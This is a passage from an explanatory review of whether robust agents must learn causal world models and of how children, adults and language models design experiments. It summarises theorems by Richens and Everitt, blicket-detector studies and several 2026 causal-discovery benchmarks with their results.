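A doctor who reliably makes the right choice on both wards is therefore acting on the right graph. But the doctor's choice shows only whether the average benefit is above or below zero. The proof uses a mixture of two interventions to find the actual probabilities.

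Suppose X does cause Y, and a ward contains some patients whose X was removed and others who have only Y. The doctor knows the proportions but not which patients are which. If a share q of the patients had X removed, the average benefit is

q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 4q

This is positive when q is below 75% and negative when it is above 75%, so the doctor's best choice flips at 75%. An observer who doesn't know how the diseases are related can work backwards from the flip. Let p be the chance that a patient whose X was removed has Y. The average benefit for such patients is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. At the flip, both choices are equally good, so

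0.75 × (5p − 2) + 0.25 × 3 = 0

and p = 20%.

The observer can do the same with patients who all caught X from contaminated food, mixed with patients who have neither disease. The doctor starts giving the drug when the food-poisoning patients make up 40% of the ward, which implies that 80% of the food-poisoning patients have Y. The chance of Y rises from 20% without X to 80% with it, so X causes Y. Similar wards where something outside sets Y would show that half of the patients have X whether Y is present or absent. The observer can then reconstruct the graph and the whole 80% table from the doctor's yes-or-no choices, without seeing either disease.

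### Larger graphs and imperfect agents

With more variables, the proof works backwards from the utility, first finding the probabilities for its direct causes, then using those to find the probabilities for their causes, and so on. At each step, interventions fix the variables not on the route being studied. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an Alignment Forum post, the intuition is that an agent can control an outcome despite many disturbances only if it accounts for how the outcome's causes work, and how their causes work in turn.

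In almost all environments, the method recovers every variable upstream of the utility. It fails only in finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much something varies but not its average, and only the average affects the utility.

Real agents make mistakes, so the flip reveals p less precisely. If the doctor's regret is never more than 0.2 points, the flip could come anywhere between 70% and 80%, because the two choices differ by at most 0.2 points in that range. The observer's estimate of p could then be anything from 14% to 25%. If the regret is never more than 0.1 points, the range for p shrinks to 17% to 23%. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. An observer may also miss weak arrows, but won't add false ones.

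In tests on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables, the method found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It achieved this even when the agent's regret could be as much as 30% of the difference in utility between its two choices.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can choose well after any of these changes, and can do so for other goals that depend on the same variables. If the doctor's hospital decided to minimise costs instead of pain, the doctor could still use what they know about how the diseases are related.

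In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that some best controller of a system responds to the system's state in a fixed way, though that response could be trivial. Their good regulator theorem is often taken to mean something stronger, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt's later theorem comes much closer to that stronger claim.

### When the data leave the graph open

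The ordinary ward's records fit both graphs equally well, so a doctor who has only those records cannot know whether to stop giving the painkiller once X is gone. Continuing loses 1 point per patient if X causes Y, while stopping loses 0.5 points per patient if Y causes X. The doctor could choose at random, continuing one time in three, for an expected loss of a third of a point in either case, which is the smallest expected loss any rule can guarantee.

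If a learning method could turn a set of training data into near-optimal choices after every local intervention, an observer could work out the causal graph from those choices. So if the data do not determine the graph, no method can guarantee such choices. The causal hierarchy theorem already implied that observation cannot answer every question about interventions, but an agent might have needed far fewer answers to choose well. Richens and Everitt show that to choose well after every local intervention, an agent needs the answer to every such question about the variables upstream of the utility.

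A learner can overcome this limit with more information. If the doctor sees that the symptoms of Y become rarer once X is gone, that is evidence that X causes Y, even before anyone on the new ward has tried the painkiller. A learner can also work out the direction of an arrow by making assumptions about the form of the noise. A doctor who will never work on a ward where something has changed X or Y doesn't need to know which causes the other.

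### Agents that change their surroundings

Most actions affect the environment. A driver who changes lanes alters the traffic, and a robot in a factory moves the things it will work on next. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that it does.

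A workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an AI agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using the sprinkler. Its decision affects whether the grass is wet, which affects its reward.

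In a simpler example, the agent's action affects B, which may affect A, and the agent scores a point if its action matches A. Both variables are 0 or 1. To find out what B does to A, an investigator considers setting B to 0, which also cuts B off from the agent's action. The investigator then mixes this with setting A to 1. The agent's best choice flips when B is set in 5/7 of cases and A in the other 2/7. If a is the chance that A is 0 when B is 0, then

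5/7 × [a − (1 − a)] = 2/7

so a = 70%.

This extension requires the investigator to already know which variables the agent sees, which variables its action directly affects, what else directly causes those affected variables, and how they respond. The workshop version also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, and the work of recovering the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. However, when several agents share an environment, one agent that adapts perfectly can be enough to recover the causal model, which then gives the best choices for the others.

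### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in an environment that doesn't change. The agents can see the whole state of the environment and can reach any state from any other. Their goals are sequences of steps, and a goal's depth is the number of steps in it. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

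The proof uses these either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a robot will press it ten times. Before it starts, it has to commit to seeing the door open either at least k times or fewer than k times. The door has a 65% chance of opening at least seven times and a 38% chance of opening at least eight times, so a competent robot chooses "at least" when k is seven and "fewer" when k is eight. Those choices show that each press has roughly a 70% chance of working.

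Longer goals give more precise estimates. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, n the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose P is 50% and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals 101 steps deep, the error is at most 10 percentage points, and at 401 steps it is at most 5. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

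This result does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next state. Suppose one button opens a door 60% of the time and another opens it 50% of the time. An agent that wants the door open presses the first button, but it would do the same if the chances were 90% and 10%, because it needs to know only which button is better. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no useful limit on the probabilities.

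The model in this theorem covers only the effects of the agent's own actions. A causal graph also covers what would happen if something else changed part of the environment.

### Objections

Few real agents meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, which, as they acknowledge, requires an agent to cope with a very large set of changes. Ten variables with two values each already allow more than a million combinations of local interventions, because each variable can be left alone, set to 0, set to 1 or reversed, and these combinations can be mixed in infinitely many ways. A thermostat keeps a room warm through cold nights and open windows without anything like a causal graph, but it would fail if someone rewired it so that its heating signal turned on the air conditioning. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete models. This is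 plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how much such an agent must know.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what changed. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. An agent that copes without being told could also do the easier task by ignoring the information. An agent could also work out the change for itself, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way to plan while uncertain about both the current state of the environment and what has changed in it.

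This reply works for agents that must choose well immediately after a change, the case Richens and Everitt focus on. It is less convincing for agents that can learn first. On each new ward, the doctor could try the painkiller on some patients and see whether it helps. An observer could still recover the graph from the choices the doctor settled on, but the doctor might have learned the answer for each ward separately without understanding why the answers differ.

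An observer can recover a causal model from an agent's behaviour even if the model does not exist inside the agent in any recognisable form. For example, a huge table that listed the best choice after every possible change would contain all the information in the causal graph, but no arrows. Richens and Everitt claim only that the agent's way of choosing is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent has "learned" one, and it does not imply that the agent reasons about causes.

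Experiments suggest that an explicit causal graph helps AI systems when they can see only part of their environment. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares programs that have a built-in causal graph with programs that do not. When both could see the whole environment and trained on matched data, they did equally well in unfamiliar conditions. When they could see only part of it, the graph limited how far errors spread.

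There is also some evidence that programs can develop internal models without anyone building them in. Richens and Everitt point to a 2022 study of a program trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the program, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the program used the representation, but the evidence covers only one program and one game.

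### Watching someone else's experiments

An agent that can experiment after a change may not need a model of its new surroundings in advance, but it needs to know how to experiment. One reason to doubt that an agent could learn this from records alone is Pearl's 2018 argument that a system that only optimises some property of the data it observes can learn associations but cannot reason about interventions.

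Whether data are observational depends on how the variables got their values, not on whether the learner set them. A student who reads a scientist's laboratory notebook has the same evidence as the scientist, as long as the student knows which values the scientist set and how.

An agent learning from records needs to know which ones came from interventions. Suppose X does not cause Y, but the two normally agree 80% of the time. An experimenter sets X by coin toss in half of a long run of records and leaves it alone in the rest. X and Y agree in 50% of the experimental records and 80% of the others, so a reader who can tell them apart will see that setting X makes no difference to Y. A reader who can't tell them apart sees 65% agreement overall, which could also mean that X has a modest effect on Y.

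The reader also has to know why the experimenter chose each value. If a doctor gave a drug mainly to healthier patients, for example, the drug could look more effective than it is. Unlike the experimenter, the reader can't choose what to test next.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program could learn to experiment from records of another program's experiments. Each record covered a system of five variables with a new causal graph. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn to see what happened. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and chose the best intervention for doing so. The learner trained only by imitating these records.

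In the training records, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlated. The researchers then let the learner run its own experiments on new systems where E depended mainly on D. When it had to maximise E, it did almost as well as possible, using a causal link that had never appeared in its training. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had given the highest value or picking the variable most strongly correlated with the target.

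Further tests showed what this success depended on:

- **Experiments on the new system.** When the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation, in both training and testing, the learner did much worse.
- **Variety in the training records.** The original records covered 1,277 different graph structures. With 428, the learner coped less well with new structures, and with 195 it did poorly.

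The learner could easily imitate the expert's experiments, because the expert always worked through all five variables in order. Interpreting the results was harder. In another test, which had ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the learner correctly experimented on combinations of variables that it had never seen the expert test together. But it needed that cue, whereas scientists often have to find out for themselves which variables are relevant.

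Lampinen and colleagues conclude that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". A language model's training text includes scientific papers and accounts of people fixing faulty programs, which describe interventions and their results. In a small test, a language model given four worked examples of an experimental method could extend it to a new case, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

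They expect learners that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies than those that learn only passively. They do not claim to have solved confounding, which misleads human experts too. The causal systems they studied were small and had no loops, and they leave open whether the results would hold in more complex ones. The learner also had a practically unlimited supply of records from an expert that experimented properly every time, whereas published accounts of experiments often leave out failures and the reasons for choosing one test over another.

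## How people and language models choose experiments

The learner in Lampinen and colleagues' study copied an expert that tested every variable in turn. People and language models investigating something unfamiliar usually have no such expert to copy, so they have to choose their own tests and decide when they have enough evidence. Psychologists have studied how well people do this, often starting with young children.

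### The blicket detector

A blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. Experimenters call those objects "blickets", a made-up word, so participants can't know beforehand which objects qualify. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the machine in *Detecting blickets* (2000), a study of children aged two to four.

*Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes an early experiment showing that children do more than count how often an object and a machine's light go together. In one version, object A lit the machine by itself, object B did not, and then A and B together lit it twice. In the other, each object was tested alone. A lit the machine three times, while B failed once and then lit it twice. In both versions, the machine lit up all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was. But children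 who saw the first version said that only A was a blicket (an object that sets off the machine), and children who saw the second said that both were.

In the first version, B never worked without A, so once we know whether A is on the machine, knowing whether B is there doesn't help us predict whether the machine will activate. The children were using conditional independence. According to *Investigating the development of causal inference*, most children can make this kind of inference by 19 months.

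Preschoolers can also use interventions to tell a chain from a fork. Suppose a switch on a toy makes two gears spin. The switch might drive both gears directly (a fork), or drive one gear that pushes the other (a chain). If someone removes the first gear and the second still spins, the first wasn't driving it. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, found that preschoolers could use this kind of evidence, and could predict the results of such tests when they already knew the structure. In a third study, Schulz and colleagues found that children's own play could produce the evidence they needed. *Inferring Unseen Causes* describes related work in which four-year-olds who had seen ambiguous evidence about a toy kept exploring it instead of turning to a new one.

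Choosing good tests on purpose seems to take longer to develop. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children aged five to eight could intervene freely on a system of three variables that was either a fork or one of two chains. They could use their results to identify a chain from age six or seven. Older children chose more informative tests, and children who chose such tests were more likely to get the answer right.

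Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) found in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* that adults, too, learn causal structure better when they can intervene than when they can only watch. But adults do not always learn better than children. Some blicket detectors light up for any blicket, while others need two at once. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) showed children and adults evidence for one rule or the other. Four- and five-year-olds readily accepted that the machine needed two objects, while adults tended to assume that one was enough. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) suggests two possible reasons: people become less open to new ideas as they learn more, and young minds may be more exploratory to begin with.

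The adults in that experiment had no say in what they saw, so they couldn't check the possibility they were neglecting.

### Testing, watching and proposing

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose their own experiments. They put a blicket detector on a website and renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants could not draw on knowledge of earlier studies. Two of the four objects were nexioms. For half of the participants, either nexiom alone lit the machine, and for the other half, the machine lit only with both.

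The 306 participants formed three groups of 102:

- Testers tried any combinations they liked, saw the results and stopped when they were ready.
- Watchers each saw the tests and results of one tester.
- Proposers chose their own tests, but the results they saw came from a tester's experiments.

Everyone then had to say which objects were nexioms and choose between the two rules. When the machine needed both objects, the results were:

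| | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Each watcher was paired with a tester and saw the same evidence, so less informative tests can't explain why the watchers did worse. They might have explained it if a psychologist had chosen the watchers' tests. The gap of 24 points must therefore come from what people did with the evidence. A tester can pick a test to answer a question they already have in mind, while a watcher may be wondering about something else when the result arrives. Testers also decided when to stop, and the pairing doesn't separate that advantage from the advantage of choosing the tests. With 51 people in each group, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 42 points.

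The proposers' results are harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests helps only if people also see the results of the tests they planned. But their description doesn't make clear whether proposers saw which tests had produced the results. If they didn't, a proposer who chose A and B could have been misled by a result that came from C and D. If they did, they had all the information the watchers had, so their own plans must have distracted them. Misleading evidence is the more likely explanation, because proposers scored 12%, while picking two objects at random would succeed 17% of the time.

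Testers ran 9.6 tests on average when the machine needed both objects and 6.4 when either one was enough. Samiei and colleagues point out that if A and B together light the machine, it might need only A, only B, or both, so one success doesn't show which objects it needs.

The number of tests people need also depends on how they start. Trying each object alone is enough when either nexiom can light the machine, since two objects light it and two don't. When the machine needs both, all four of these tests fail, which leaves 11 possible sets of nexioms: six pairs, four triples and all four objects. Someone who instead tries three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time, can identify the nexioms in four tests, because the machine stays dark exactly when the missing object is a nexiom. So this rule is harder to discover for people who begin with single objects, as most of these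 adults did, but it isn't inherently harder.

Stopping early may also have mattered. The 34 testers who got both the objects and the rule right for this machine ran 11.2 tests on average, which means the other 17 averaged about six.

### Language models with the same machine

Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the same choice of tests. This table shows how often they and the human testers got both the objects and the rule right:

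| | Machine needs both | Either will do |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Like adults, every model did worse when the machine needed both objects. GPT-5 still did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans on this rule, but they defined top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

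These models date from 2025, and the ordinary blicket task has since become too easy to be informative. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the standard versions. The researchers made the task harder by changing the rule partway through, so an agent had to notice that its earlier conclusion no longer held.

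### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

Learners can also go wrong by choosing tests that their current guess is bound to pass. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and become more confident. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits the guess also fits this rule, so only a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1-2-3, could have exposed the mistake.

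Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced it, though 21 found it eventually. Those six ran an average of 1.79 tests that did not fit their current guess for every test that did, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists call the preference for evidence that supports one's current guess confirmation bias.

The same habit could mislead someone using a blicket detector. If the machine lights up only when A and B are both on it, a person who believes that either is enough and tries only combinations containing both will see it light up every time.

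In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models number puzzles like Wason's, with up to 45 tests each. Without help, the models found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and those that ran more tests against their own guesses tended to do better. The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they told the model to make its next triple the opposite of the last in some respect. In the other, they asked it to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that didn't.

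Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among the five that answered directly, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

The prompts were fat-handed interventions, in Eronen's sense of affecting several variables at once, so we can't conclude that reducing confirmation bias caused the improvement. In nine of the ten cases where Jhaveri and colleagues report the length of the reasoning models' responses, the prompts also made the models write more per turn, which may have helped by itself. The researchers also found that training models on responses to the first prompt improved their performance on blicket tasks, so whatever the models learned was not specific to numbers.

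A test that fits a guess can show that the guess is too broad, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" but the rule is "even numbers below ten, going up by two", then 8-10-12 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess needs narrowing. Someone who doesn't know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad needs both tests that fit it and tests that don't.

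### Experiments on a budget

In a blicket task, tests don't use up a budget, and each one gives a clear answer. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a limited budget for collecting noisy data, which it used to find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate their effects. The model could spend its budget on observations or on experiments in which it set one or more variables to values of its choice. Experiments used up more of the budget than observations. The variables had random names, so a model couldn't use general knowledge, and all of them were measured, so there were no hidden confounders.

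The main difficulty is distinguishing direct effects from total effects, which requires experiments that change one candidate cause while holding the others fixed.

Liu and colleagues ran 13 models through 6,727 tasks and traced wrong answers to the first step that failed. In systems with linear effects, 94% of the errors they traced came from experimental design. The model never tested the variable, tested it without holding the others fixed, or used too small a sample. In nonlinear systems, the figure was 84.5%.

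A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports this diagnosis. When the researchers gave the model data from controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the experiments had left the other variables free, it did so in only nine. The model could usually interpret good evidence, but it did not reliably notice when the experiments were suited to a different question.

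The 94% figure largely reflects one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the traced errors, and no other model in the breakdown made more than 134. The figure also leaves out what the models could have learned from the observations they collected. When there are no hidden causes, an analyst can find the direct causes by comparing cases that match on the right variables. When Liu and colleagues ran this analysis on the models' own data and treated the results as available to the models, the share of errors due to design fell to 31%. Most of the other errors were then classed as cases where a model had collected enough data to find the answer but never worked it out.

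Six models worked on the same 15 systems. Two ran about ten controlled experiments per system, and the other four ran at most one. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in every system. The two weakest models gathered adequate experimental evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet gave exactly the right answer 13% and 33% of the time. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model investigated properly.

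Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the models without retraining them:

| Change | Exactly right answers | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | from 17% to 78% | from none to at least one in 15% of runs |
| Limit on the size of each purchase | from 21% to 64% | from 22% to 73% of runs |
| Written procedure, given to three models | 87%, 73% and 40% afterwards | from none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per run |

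With a larger budget, the model tested more variables but still rarely held the others fixed. In nonlinear systems, however, the larger budget raised the median number of controlled experiments from 4 to 14.

The purchase limit is the most surprising of these because it helped by removing an option. It worked best at seven cases per purchase, close to the 6.6 cases that a well-designed experiment needed. Liu and colleagues think it helped by setting a sample size that the model would not have chosen.

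They conclude that written instructions can produce the right behaviour but not the capability behind it, because the three instructed models still did worse than GPT-6 Astra. That conclusion seems too strong. Two other models also ran controlled experiments without being told to, but found exactly the right causes only 60% and 53% of the time. Two of the three models that needed instructions did better, so holding other variables fixed is evidently only part of the skill.

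### Repairing a system with hidden causes

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses systems more like those that scientists and engineers face. In the main task, something has gone wrong in a working system such as a greenhouse or hospital ward, and the model has about 25 controls to choose from and 15 experiments to find a fix. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so common sense is a poor guide.

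Each system has one of nine causal structures, which can mislead an investigator in different ways. For example:

- A hidden confounder makes a control look harmful when it would help.
- A selection process filters the records, so the correlations in them are misleading.
- A control improves the reported measurement without improving the true outcome.
- A treatment works only within a certain range of doses.

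To pass, a model must recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best available improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with publicly available weights passed in less than 4%. Results varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems on three attempts.

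When two independent causes each produced part of the loss, GPT-6 Astra found a sufficient fix in one of 18 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Removing a cause that accounts for 60% of a loss produces a large, encouraging improvement but still fails the test, and the models rarely recommended fixes for both causes. They did equally badly when a treatment helped one group and harmed another, because the fix then had to limit the treatment to the group it helped and also remove a second cause.

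Chen and colleagues recorded how far each investigation got. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control by itself in 59% of systems, so it often failed at the first step. GPT-6 Astra did so in 94%, and in 89% it also moved the control in the helpful direction, but it tried a complete fix in only half. When it failed, it was usually missing a second control or the right dose. Advising a model that already tests single variables sensibly to hold everything else fixed wouldn't solve this problem, because some fixes require changing two things together.

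Some models also lost track of their earlier results. In the standard task, a model receives only its latest result and its own notes, though it can use code to look up earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, but the same change made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Recovering the whole graph

Both of these benchmarks concern the causes of one outcome. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) instead tested whether models could find every arrow among four to seven variables, using some observations and a few structural interventions on single variables. The study compared two language models with PC, a standard algorithm that uses independences to find a Markov equivalence class. It added a simple rule for choosing interventions: set the variable with the most undecided arrows,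 and see which of its neighbours respond.

The scores below combine the share of reported arrows that were right with the share of true arrows that were found:

| | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Random graphs scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing. PC scores badly on observations alone partly because it leaves an arrow's direction undecided when the data do not determine it. Interventions supply the missing information, and its score triples. The language models assigned more directions than PC before any interventions, and interventions improved their graphs only a little, if at all.

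The comparison covered only two models and 48 systems, with at most 50 observations of each system. At the two levels with the least data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than the PC algorithm, whose independence tests become unreliable in small samples.

### Why the scores don't form one scale

GPT-6 Astra's 100% on Liu and colleagues' systems and 43% on Chen and colleagues' come from tasks with different standards of success:

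| Task | What counts as success | Hidden causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Samiei and colleagues | The right objects and the right one of two rules | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Exactly the right direct causes of one outcome | No |
| Chen and colleagues | A nearly optimal fix and a mostly correct explanation | Yes |
| Deb and colleagues | Partial credit for each correct arrow | No |

The ranking of models can also change between sets of tasks, even within one project. In Chen and colleagues' second set, the question specified the comparison or decision to make, and the model had only four turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on the main part of that set, although it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored no higher than 77%.

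Simple programs are a more useful comparison because they were tested on the same systems as the models. On Liu and colleagues' linear systems, a program that only analysed observations found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. Six language models, given larger budgets, did so in 16 of 48 trials combined. On Chen and colleagues' repair tasks, a program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed about half of the systems, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra's 53%. The programs had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew what kind of system to expect, whereas a language model has to work out which method suits the problem.

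Evidence is mixed on whether statistical tools help language models. In Liu and colleagues' linear systems, four basic tools improved accuracy more than multiplying the budget by 125. In Deb and colleagues' benchmark, models with such tools ran more calculations and fewer interventions. Their scores with interventions fell from 31.7% to 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 22.9% to 18.8% for GPT-5.4.
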